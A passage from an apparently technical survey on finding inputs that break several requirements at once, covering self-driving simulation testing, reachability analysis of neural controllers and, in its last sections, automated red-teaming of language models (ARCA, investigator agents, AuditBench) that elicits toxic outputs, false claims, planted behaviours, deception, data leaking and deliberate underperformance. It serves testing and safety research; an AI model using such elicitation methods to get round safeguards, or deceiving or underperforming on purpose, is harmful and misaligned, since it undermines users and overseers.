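where c is the number of times the interval has led to one of the combinations it has kept, T is the number of times it has tried the interval and t is the number of tests so far. The second term is larger for intervals that it has rarely tried. For each variable, the sampler picks the interval with the highest score and then a random value within it. It makes this choice separately for each variable, so it can miss failures that depend on a particular pairing of values, such as a high speed with a late turn.

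This search aims at joint violations because breaking every rule is the worst outcome under any rulebook, but it may pursue them inefficiently. With five rules in a strict order, a run that breaks only the top rule outranks one that breaks the other four. The sampler would delete the run with four failures, even if it was a better starting point for breaking all five.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested the sampler on a car approaching a junction with five other vehicles. The car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of them, which gave five requirements. The table shows how many of these requirements the searches broke at once.

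| Priorities among the five requirements | One simulation at a time | Five at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Strict order | 4 | 5 |
| Partial order | 4 | 5 |

Viswanadha and colleagues also joined the five requirements into a single objective that a run could violate only by breaking all five. An older VerifAI sampler found no violations of this objective. All five margins were in metres, so the scale problem cannot explain this result. Keeping the objectives separate may have helped by rewarding partial progress. But the comparison changed both the sampler and the objective, so it does not show how much each change contributed. They also report the comparison for only one type of junction.

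### Combinations broken in ScenicRules

Chang and colleagues' ScenicRules benchmark applies a later version of this sampler to 19 driving rules. Of its 227 scenarios, 200 describe ordinary traffic. A selection algorithm chose them from several thousand possible arrangements of vehicles, pedestrians and manoeuvres, so that every arrangement it left out was similar to one it had chosen. The other 27 recreate situations from collision reports filed in California. A language model translated these reports into Scenic programs, and a person usually made minor corrections.

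One of the two driving agents follows a given path using fixed rules, and the other learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of the applicable rules each agent broke at least once and how many different combinations of rules it broke. Five of the 19 rules concern pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, so only 14 apply when no such road users are present.

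| Scenarios | Agent | Rules broken | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Fixed rules | 13 of 14 | 168 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Learned | 14 of 14 | 205 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | Fixed rules | 18 of 19 | 291 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | Learned | 19 of 19 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Fixed rules | 13 of 14 | 144 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 14 of 14 | 100 |
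| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Fixed rules | 18 of 19 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 19 of 19 | 40 |

Each ordinary group contains 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, so the learned agent's 350 combinations came from 3,000 runs, or about one new combination every nine runs. Nineteen rules can be kept or broken in 524,288 combinations. Many of these cannot occur, and nobody knows how many of the rest the search missed. The near-accident groups have far fewer scenarios, so their lower totals do not show that failures there are less varied.

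Which combinations count as most severe depends on how the requirements are prioritised, and people do not fully agree on the priorities. Chang and colleagues compared their ordering with human choices between pairs of driving paths in 92 situations. The ordering matched the majority's preference in about 81 percent of cases. Individual people typically agree with the majority about 84 percent of the time, so much of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among people. In one situation, pedestrians walked up close to the car. Swerving to keep a safe distance ranked higher under the rulebook, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

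### When one score works as well

The best direct evidence on whether separate objectives help comes from the TESTNAV experiments. Arif and colleagues searched for combinations of distortions, such as blur and noise, that make a model fail, using loss of performance and similarity to the original inputs as their two objectives. These are not two requirements on the model, but the comparison between search methods is still relevant.

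Four types of distortion at six levels each give 1,296 combinations. Arif and colleagues ran all of them on four datasets with two similarity measures each, so they knew the true first front in all eight cases. They then scored each search on how quickly it found that front. A score of 1 would mean finding the whole front immediately, and random search scores about 0.5.

The searches compared with TESTNAV included two that used only the smaller of the two objectives as their score. This has the same form as minimising the largest margin, since the score is high only when both objectives are. On images, TESTNAV reached 0.70 and 0.69, while the better single-score search reached 0.56 and 0.55. But across the eight cases, TESTNAV was best in three and a single-score search in five. Arif and colleagues conclude that TESTNAV is more efficient when the front is broad, but on the largest front,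 with 30 combinations, a simple single-score search reached 0.75 and TESTNAV 0.69.

The experiment also requires finding the whole Pareto front, while a tester who wants joint violations needs only the part where every requirement fails. The whole front includes its ends, where one objective is excellent and the other poor, and NSGA-II is designed to preserve those. TESTNAV had to try between 36 and 89 percent of all combinations to recover a whole front. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer a Pareto search when a well-scaled combined score is available and the tester needs only one input that breaks every requirement.

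### Five findings or one fault

A run that breaks five rules may have only one cause, sometimes because the rules overlap. A car that hits the vehicle ahead has also come too close to it, and a car that leaves the drivable area has also left its lane. When breaking rule A always breaks rule B, the joint violation set of A and B is the same as the violation set of A, so adding B to the search achieves nothing. The two junction failures from ScenicRules each broke three rules largely for this reason. The crash broke the rules on collision, front clearance and time to collision, and the swerve broke those on drivable area, correct side of the road and lane keeping.

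In other cases, one mistake causes several separate violations. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow. It hesitated so long that it crossed on red, breaking the rules for both yellow and red lights.

Chang and colleagues count each combination of broken rules once, but this count can differ from the number of faults. One fault can produce several combinations, for instance if the car is speeding in only some of the crashes. Two unrelated faults can also break the same rules.

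Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, group violations by cause instead. They tested Apollo, which has separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route. Their search has two objectives: closeness to a safety violation and difference from earlier tests. GPT-4 writes the first tests and suggests new ones when the search stalls. Tian and colleagues traced each violation to the module operations that had gone wrong and treated violations with different causes as different types.

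| Search, 24 hours | Tests | Tests with violations | Types by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3,756 | 313 | 10 |
| Random first tests | 3,922 | 308 | 10 |
| No new suggestions when stuck | 3,352 | 138 | 6 |
| MOSAT, based on NSGA-II | 3,541 | 57 | 6 |

The full method found 313 violations, more than five times as many as MOSAT, an earlier search. But those violations had only ten types of cause, less than twice as many as MOSAT found. The table also shows that most of the benefit came from the suggestions made when the search was stuck. Having GPT-4 write the first tests mainly reduced the time to the first violation, from 39 minutes to 11.

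Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, automatically sort collisions by point of impact, relative speed and angle, which gives 968 possible types. They criticise DoppelTest, a tool that uses violations directly as objectives, for finding the same problems repeatedly. Their own tool, EVITA, uses NSGA-II to search for many varied interactions between as few self-driving cars as possible, and it produced a wider variety than DoppelTest. Sorting by impact takes much less work than tracing each failure through the software, but a single planning fault can cause crashes at many speeds and angles and so be counted as several types.

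A tester can check for a common cause by repairing the suspected fault and rerunning the test. If the car now neither hesitates on yellow nor crosses on red, both violations came from the same fault.

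## Searching over sequences of actions

Some failures take several steps to set up. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* describes one for a self-driving car. It starts to rain, fog builds up, and the vehicle in front pulls away, so the tested car accelerates. The vehicle in front then brakes hard. To find such a failure, a tester has to search over sequences of changes to the car's surroundings.

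With b options at each of T steps, there are bᵀ sequences. In the driving experiment from the same paper, a test has about 17 options per step and up to 2,500 steps, which gives around 10³⁰⁰⁰ sequences. But many of them pass through similar states. If what happens next depends only on the current state and the next action (the Markov property), a method can store what it learns about a state and reuse it for every sequence that reaches that state. Methods differ mainly in what they store, such as how promising each action is, how likely a failure is from that state, or whether failure is certain.

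### At one moment or during one run

Let mᵢ(t) be the margin of requirement i at time t. A run breaks every requirement at some point if

maxᵢ minₜ mᵢ(t) < 0,

where the formula takes each requirement's lowest margin during the run and then the largest of these. The run breaks them all at the same moment if

minₜ maxᵢ mᵢ(t) < 0,

where the formula takes the largest margin at each moment and then the lowest of these.

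| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap margin | 4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Speed margin | 3 | 6 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Larger of the two | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

This run breaks the gap requirement at time 2 and the speed limit at time 4. It never breaks both at the same time, since the larger of the two margins never falls below 2.

Whether the violations must occur at the same moment or just in the same run depends on the requirements. Two aircraft are dangerously close only if they are near each other vertically and horizontally at the same moment. A car's failure to reach its destination on time shows only at the end, so a tester who also checks for speeding has to consider the whole run.

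When a model can break requirements at different points in a run, the search has to keep track of which ones it has already broken. Two cars can have the same position and speed when only one of them has run a red light, and the search should treat them differently. The tester can add a yes-or-no flag to the state for each requirement, but six flags multiply the number of possible states by 64.

### Learning which change to make next

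MORLOT, the method in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, builds each test one change at a time while the simulation runs. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for each pair of state and action. The value estimates the total future reward after taking that action. MORLOT has a separate table for each requirement, and the rewards are meant to rise as the car comes closer to breaking that requirement. It works as follows:

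1. It resets the simulation and starts an empty test.
2. It observes the state, including the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the pedestrian and the weather.
3. It finds the unbroken requirement that earned the highest reward after the previous change, and makes the change with the highest value in that requirement's table. Sometimes it makes a random change instead. The chance of this falls from 100 to 10 percent over the first fifth of the search.
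4. It records the new reward for every requirement, updates all the tables and adds the state and the change to the test.
5. If the test has broken a requirement, it saves the test in an archive, which keeps the shortest test for each requirement, and removes that requirement from the list of unbroken ones.
6. It returns to step 2, or to step 1 when the simulation ends.

After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning changes the table entry to

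Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. MORLOT uses α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and the reward for most violations is 1,000,000. If the table starts at zero, the first violation raises the entry for the final action to 10,000. When a later run takes the action that leads to that state, its entry rises by about 90. Knowledge of the failure therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time.

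The experiment tested Transfuser, which was then the highest-ranked public driving system on a leaderboard for the CARLA simulator. Each method had ten four-hour runs on each of three roads: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. The table shows in how many of its 30 runs each method broke each requirement. MOSA and FITEST are the evolutionary methods that build test suites.

| Requirement | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
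|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Do not hit vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Do not hit pedestrians | 16 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Do not hit fixed objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the destination in time | 17 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

MORLOT broke an average of 2.8 of the six requirements per run, compared with 1.4 for random search, 1.0 for FITEST and 0.7 for MOSA. Only MORLOT made the car hit another vehicle, for instance by having the vehicle in front stop abruptly and drift slowly out of the camera's view. MOSA and FITEST must choose a whole sequence before the simulation starts, and they receive its score only at the end. Each simulation took about five minutes, so a run had time for about 48 simulations, or eight generations of six tests.

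With so few simulations, MORLOT probably revisited only a small part of its enormous set of states. Some of its advantage may therefore come from reacting to the situation at each step rather than from the learned values, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Random search did better than MORLOT on the requirement that the car reach its destination. This may be because the published reward formula gives a higher reward the closer the car is to its destination, while a search for failures needs the opposite.

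MORLOT looks for separate violations, and the results do not show how often one simulation broke several requirements. To search for joint violations, a tester could mark every requirement as unbroken at the start of each simulation, then continue searching with the remaining requirements after the first violation. The order of violations would then matter. If a crash ends the simulation, it has to come last, but a rule that always pursues the nearest violation may cause the crash first.

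### Finding likely sequences

MORLOT keeps each change small enough to be physically possible, but a possible sequence can still be extremely unlikely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search for the most likely path to a failure and applies it to near collisions between aircraft with a collision-avoidance system. The tester supplies a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as maximising the probability of the whole sequence, subject to its last state being in the failure set E.

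The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and reinforcement learning is designed to maximise sums of rewards. The reward at each step is therefore the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Suppose one failure needs a single gust with probability 0.001 and nine ordinary steps with probability 0.9 each, while another needs ten mildly unusual steps with probability 0.3 each. The logarithms add up to −7.9 for the first sequence and −12.0 for the second, so the search favours the first, which is about 66 times as likely.

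*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard form, in which a run that ends without a failure also loses points equal to the distance by which it missed. This brings back the scale problem, because ten ordinary steps that miss by 5 metres score −1.1 − 5 = −6.1, which is higher than the score for the gust that causes a real failure. The tester has to make the penalty large enough to prevent this. For joint violations, E would contain the states in which every flag is set, and the largest scaled margin could replace the distance.

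According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator can be a black box as long as it returns the likelihood of each step and whether a failure has occurred. Lee also describes a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which is useful for comparing a new release with an old one. When *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared two search algorithms, deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and did so more efficiently.

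The most likely failure may account for only a small share of all failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) therefore aims to sample from the whole distribution of failures, in which the probability of each failing sequence is its original probability divided by the total probability of failure. In principle, a tester could do this by running random sequences and keeping those that fail, but almost none would fail on a reliable system.

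*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) avoids the waste by first calculating v(s), the probability of failure from each state s. This is 1 for a failure state, and for any other state it is the average of v over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The method then picks each disturbance with a probability proportional to its original probability times v of the state it leads to. Suppose calm air has probability 0.9 and leads to a state with v = 0.01, while a gust has probability 0.1 and leads to one with v = 0.5. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the method picks the gust 85 percent of the time. Sequences built this way follow the distribution of failures exactly if v is exact, but calculating v for every state is feasible only when there are few states.

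*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) replaces this calculation with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The method, DiFS, repeatedly generates sequences, runs them and retrains the model to produce sequences with a requested margin. On five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, its samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of earlier methods. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies DiFS and adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner, and notes that DiFS is especially good at finding varied failures. Both methods rely on the tester's probabilities for the disturbances, so errors in those probabilities can make unlikely failures appear likely.

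### Working backwards from the failure

A tester who knows the controller's weights and the physics can instead calculate which starting states lead to failure. Let F(x) be the state one step after x when the controller chooses the action, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The states that lead to U in exactly k steps form the backward reachable set Bₖ, where

B₀ = U and Bₖ = {x ∈ X : F(x) ∈ Bₖ₋₁}.

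Each step is another preimage. If Uᵢ is the set of states that break requirement i, the starting states that lead to a joint violation within K steps are

- ⋃ₖ ⋂ᵢ Bₖ(Uᵢ), if the requirements must fail at the same moment;
- ⋂ᵢ ⋃ₖ Bₖ(Uᵢ), if they may fail at different moments of the run.

A tester who has the sets for each requirement can combine them either way. No flags are needed here, because each starting state leads to only one run.

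Approximation errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose a system halves its state at each step, and U runs from 8 to 10. The true sets of states that reach U in one, two and three steps run from 16 to 20, 32 to 40 and 64 to 80. If an outer approximation adds 1 unit at each end in every step, it gives 15 to 21, 29 to 43 and 57 to 87. The error at each end grows from 1 to 3 to 7, because every step doubles the old error and adds 1. An inner approximation that loses 1 unit at each end in every step gives 17 to 19, 35 to 37 and 71 to 73, so the share of the true set it covers falls from 50 to 25 to 12.5 percent.

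Errors also arise when a method discards the relations between variables. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares two ways of calculating forwards which states can be reached. Concrete reachability keeps only a range for each variable after each step. Symbolic reachability preserves the relations between variables by carrying linear bounds in terms of the starting state through all the steps. If each step rotates a square by 45 degrees and the method then draws a new upright box around the result, the box is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the true square has not grown. Errors build up in the same way when calculating backwards. One remedy is to join all the steps into a single deep network and compute one preimage, as Kotha and colleagues did with ten copies of their control network. However, each step then adds layers that the method has to relax.

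*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains how to take one backward step when the physics is nonlinear. An optimiser bounds the lowest and highest values of each variable from which the next state can land in the target, forming a box around the true set. The method then looks for an inner approximation, the largest part of the box whose next states all land in the target. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine backward sets like these with forward sets from the starting states. They note that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because earlier techniques did not scale well.

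Controllers with internal memory need a different method. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes the set of all pairs that combine a starting state with the state reached some steps later. Restricting the starting state gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state gives the backward reachable set.

### Some sequence or every sequence

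When a pilot, other drivers or the weather can also act, a starting state no longer determines the run. Let F(x, a) be the state that follows x after action a. There are then two backward sets, both starting from U:

- Sₖ = U ∪ {x : F(x, a) ∈ Sₖ₋₁ for some a}, the states from which some sequence leads to failure within k steps;
- Eₖ = U ∪ {x : F(x, a) ∈ Eₖ₋₁ for every a}, the states from which every sequence does.

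If a tester controls the traffic, Sₖ contains the states from which the tester can cause a failure. If the controller chooses the actions, Eₖ contains the states from which no controller could prevent a failure. The optimisation method above combines both kinds of set when there are unknown disturbances. Its box contains every state from which some disturbance leads to the target, but its inner set contains only states from which every disturbance does, so more computation cannot always make the two match.

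*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the part of the ARCH-COMP competition for systems with neural controllers. In one example, an aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending. A network gives advice every second, and the pilot may have up to three accelerations to choose from, so ten seconds allow up to 59,049 sequences. The aircraft must avoid the intruder whatever the pilot chooses. Most tools could not cover every choice, so the organisers allowed two simpler strategies: always taking the middle acceleration, or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

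| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle choice | Closest choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At 22.5 feet per second, some starting states are in S but none are in E. The result at 19.5 feet per second does not prove that every sequence is safe, because moving closer now may trigger stronger advice a second later, so another sequence could be more dangerous overall.

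With several requirements, the intersection of their separate S sets is only an outer approximation of the S set for the joint violation, even when each separate set is exact. For example, from one state, hard braking might break the rule on smooth driving and swerving might break the rule on lane keeping, while no sequence of actions breaks both. That state is in the S set for each rule but not in the one for the joint violation.

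### Certified sets for a falling robot

PREMAP computes inner and outer sets in separate runs. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both at once, for networks that use learned polynomials instead of ReLU. It represents each polynomial in Bernstein form, which makes it easy to bound because its values lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. The target is a list of linear inequalities, so it can describe a joint violation at the final step.

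BernBRS encloses each polynomial between two parallel lines. These lines give linear bounds on every inequality, and the bounds define the inner and outer sets much as in PREMAP. BernBRS also works backwards from the target to discard inputs that cannot reach it. Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the bounds is exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions. BernBRS uses these contributions to choose the next split. If it stops early, both sets are still valid as long as the outer set includes all the unfinished parts.

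Albool and Shoukry applied this to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions. Its controller had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The robot fell eight times in 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, and they analysed five of these falls. They replaced the physics with a linear approximation along each recorded path and merged it with the controller, which gave two layers per time step. Going back 20 steps, or one second, produced a network with 40 layers and 3,360 neurons. The 200 calculations took 12.4 hours on graphics processors, averaging just under four minutes each.

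The resulting sets contain starting states that are certain to lead to a fall and exclude states that are certain not to, but these guarantees hold only for the linear approximation. In one of the five cases, the approximation's path differed from the recorded path by more than the width of the smaller input region's margin around it. The experiment did not test joint violations, because its target was a single condition, that the robot tilt forward by at least 1 radian.

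The sets were less accurate for larger networks. On image classifiers for CIFAR-10, widening the four hidden layers from 100 to 500 neurons cut the inner set's coverage from 65 to 48 percent with one training method, and from 25 to 2 percent with another. For the networks with 2 percent coverage, the outer set excluded almost nothing. The largest classifiers had 2.3 million parameters, and no calculation took more than 176 seconds. BernBRS can therefore process networks of this size, but the sets it returns may provide very little information about them.

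### Certificates that cover every future step

Searching back 20 steps misses failures that take 21. A safety certificate avoids this limit by using a function V that marks a state x as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. Every marked state must satisfy the safety requirement, and the state that follows a marked state must also be marked. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. A verifier has to check only one step, so errors do not accumulate.

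*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* trains a neural network to serve as V. In theory, V(x) is the worst violation under the best possible control, so a positive value means that every sequence of control actions fails. In practice, the researchers fix one backup controller, so a better controller might be able to save a state that the certificate doesn't mark as safe.

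The network usually breaks the two conditions in some regions at first. The standard method finds individual bad states with a gradient attack and retrains the network on them, but the attack may miss other regions. The new method finds whole boxes with a collection of decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does, and retrains the network on violations sampled from them. When it has found no more violations for some time, it calls an exact verifier and resumes training if the verifier finds one.

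The table compares the two approaches. "Safe states marked" is the share of truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe, estimated from 100-step simulations.

| Task | State variables | Safe states marked, attack | Time | Safe states marked, boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | not finished | 9,000 s | 61.6% | 1,729 s |
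| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |

Finding whole regions saved time on every task, although the attack's times varied greatly between the three repetitions. It substantially enlarged the certified region only on the robot arm. There, training with the boxes produced a certificate after about 2,130 rounds, while training with uniformly sampled violations produced none within 5,000. On cart-pole, the boxes fitted the curved boundary of the violation set poorly. All these certificates had just two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

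The researchers also used the racing car's certificate to override unsafe steering. With this override, the car did not crash in five simulated runs with obstacles, whereas the normal controller crashed in all five and the backup controller in four. The proof applies to a learned model of the car's motion, so it holds for the real car only as far as that model is accurate.

### How large a controller current tools can verify

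The ARCH-COMP results show how much harder repeated decisions are than single ones. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs or 6 outputs. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Tools that proved it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 0.1–3 s |
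| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3 | 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | 0 | – |

In the attitude-control benchmark, the system is unsafe only if all six variables are in their forbidden ranges at the same moment, so any failure is a joint violation. A tool can prove safety by showing that at least one variable is outside its forbidden range at every moment.

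The number of neurons explains only part of the difficulty. The docking benchmark has simple physics, but its safety condition is nonlinear because it compares the spacecraft's speed with its distance from the other spacecraft, and each is the square root of a sum of squares. One tool's reachable set grew out of control even though the simulated paths looked stable. On cart-pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. Only the tool CORA reported a proof, after shrinking each starting range to 40 percent of its length, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume.

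CORA's running time also depends on how the controller was trained. On a navigation task with two controllers of the same size, CORA took 412 seconds for the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

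## Searching for prompts to language models

Much, but not all, of black-box search carries over to language models. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a search cannot adjust it slightly as it could a throttle setting. The same prompt can also produce a different response each time. No formula measures qualities such as politeness, so another language model usually judges the responses, and some of its judgments are wrong.

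No current method computes the set of prompts that make a large language model break its requirements. The transformers in the verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. There are also too many prompts to test exhaustively. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies small models, but even their vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ prompts of ten tokens. *Lumos* (2025) instead tests a claim about a chosen distribution of prompts, for instance that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99. The tester draws prompts from that distribution, counts the safe responses and computes a confidence interval for that probability.

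### The probability of a joint violation

For a prompt x, let J(x) be the probability that a single response breaks every requirement. If the model always picks the most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding, J(x) is either 0 or 1. Otherwise the tester has to estimate J(x) by sampling responses and counting those that break every requirement.

Multiplying the separate violation rates is not a safe shortcut. Suppose a model should be both truthful and polite, and two prompts produce these responses:

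| Response | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True and polite | 0% | 50% |
| True but rude | 50% | 0% |
| False but polite | 50% | 0% |
| False and rude | 0% | 50% |

Each prompt breaks each requirement half the time, so multiplying the rates gives a J of 25 percent for both prompts. The correct values are 0 and 50 percent.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves limits on the probability that several events all happen, which apply to J. J is at most the smallest separate rate, and at least 1 minus the sum of the amounts by which the rates fall short of 1. If the violations are independent, J equals the product of the separate rates. If a prompt breaks each of five requirements in 90 percent of responses, J is between 50 and 90 percent. If it breaks each in 10 percent, J is between 0 and 10 percent, and would be 0.001 percent if the violations were independent.

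Multiplying rates averaged over many prompts causes the same error, as it did for inputs to the two-neuron network.

### Counting unmet instructions

Tests of instruction following show unusually clearly whether a model meets several requirements at once, because a short program can check conditions such as a word limit. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions each, and 500 programming tasks with one to six. They chose instructions that a single response could satisfy all at once.

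Models followed some instructions much less often when the prompt contained others. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a length limit 99 percent of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20 percent of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97 to 2 percent. Rates measured one instruction at a time therefore predict poorly how often a model will follow several at once. For five writing instructions, multiplying such rates to estimate the share of responses that followed all five gave an average error of 21 percentage points. Multiplying rates measured with all five instructions present reduced the error to 4 points.

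That smaller error concerns responses that meet every instruction, so it doesn't justify multiplying failure rates to estimate how many responses break every instruction. Those responses are usually much rarer, so a little dependence between failures changes their rate by a much larger factor. Suppose a model breaks each of five instructions in 10 percent of responses. If the failures are independent, 59 percent of responses follow all five instructions and 0.001 percent break all five. Now suppose each instruction is still broken 10 percent of the time, but 1 percent of responses break all five and the remaining failures are independent. Then 61 percent of responses follow all five, but the share that breaks all five is a thousand times higher.

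Harada and colleagues report the share of instructions that models follow and the share of responses that follow every instruction. These two figures do not determine the joint violation rate, which is the share of responses that break every instruction. If models follow 80 percent of five instructions overall and half the responses follow all five, the joint violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12.5 percent. To find the rate, a tester has to record how many instructions each response breaks. This count can also guide a search, since a prompt whose responses break four of the five instructions is a promising starting point.

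*SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar decline in programming tasks. Most of the advanced models it tested scored below 50 percent for following every instruction when given three or more. They did better when they could revise their code over several turns.

### Searching for the prompt and the response together

An early method treated the response as something to search for too. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which looks for a prompt x and an output o that together satisfy a list of conditions. For example, the prompt should be in French and the output in English. ARCA maximises

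φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where φ adds up the scores for the conditions, p(o | x) is the probability that the model answers x with o, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is there because o must be what the model actually produces. If p(o | x) is above one half, greedy decoding is certain to produce o.

ARCA changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate the score for every possible replacement, computes the exact score for the most promising ones and keeps the best. It needs the model's weights to compute the gradients. Jones and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. When they looked for harmless prompts that produce toxic outputs, ARCA regularly found examples, while an earlier method called AutoPrompt found none.

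Adding up scores is risky in a search for joint violations, because a high score on one condition can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a candidate must score at least 0.5 on each of three conditions. A candidate with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher total than one with 0.6 on all three, but only the second meets every condition. Jones and colleagues checked the prompt and the output against separate thresholds, so such cases did not count as successes.

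### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA starts again for every target. An investigator model learns from many targets, so it can propose prompts for a new one straight away. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one as follows:

1. They ran ordinary prompts through the target model and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response.
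2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each desired response. Further training favoured the prompts that made the response more likely.
3. They repeated the second step, penalising prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

Without the penalty, the investigator tends to rely on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. When the behaviour to elicit is described in words, one model writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then searches for a prompt that produces that response.

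Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts per target, the investigator elicited 85 percent of the false claims and 81 percent of the abnormal behaviours. Using 75 prompts per target, combined from three rounds of training, raised the share of false claims elicited to 93 percent, which suggests that different strategies work for different claims.

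Most prompts could have failed and still produced these figures. If each prompt independently had about a 7 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would include at least one success 85 percent of the time. Llama-3.1 8B was also the judge, so some successes may be responses that it misclassified.

For a joint violation, the description could list all the failures that one response must show. A tester could also score each failure separately and reward the investigator for the lowest score, so that the investigator cannot succeed by making one failure more extreme.

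A tester can also use a model that has not been trained for the search. *AuditBench* (2026) gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of tools and instructs it to find a behaviour that researchers have planted in the target model. It runs each combination of target and tools 16 times because a single investigation is unreliable. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) instead trains a model to ask questions about images. The paper measures how often the target answers wrongly and how varied the failures are, so that many versions of one question do not count as broad coverage.

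### Scoring several kinds of failure

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for six kinds of failure at once, including deception, leaking data and deliberately performing badly. The method uses a language model to rewrite promising prompts, runs the new prompts and scores each response for every kind of failure. It looks for a set of prompts with the highest weighted total score, subject to limits on the set's size and minimum levels of variety and coverage.

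On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search found 47 confirmed failures. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, found 23. The detector that scored the responses was 89 percent accurate.

Like other searches that build test suites, this one does not look for prompts that cause several failures at once, because six prompts that each cause a different failure would satisfy its coverage condition. A tester who wants such prompts could replace the weighted total with the lowest of the six scores or use a Pareto search. But all six failures may rarely be possible in one response, so smaller combinations are probably better targets.

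### Describing the failing prompts

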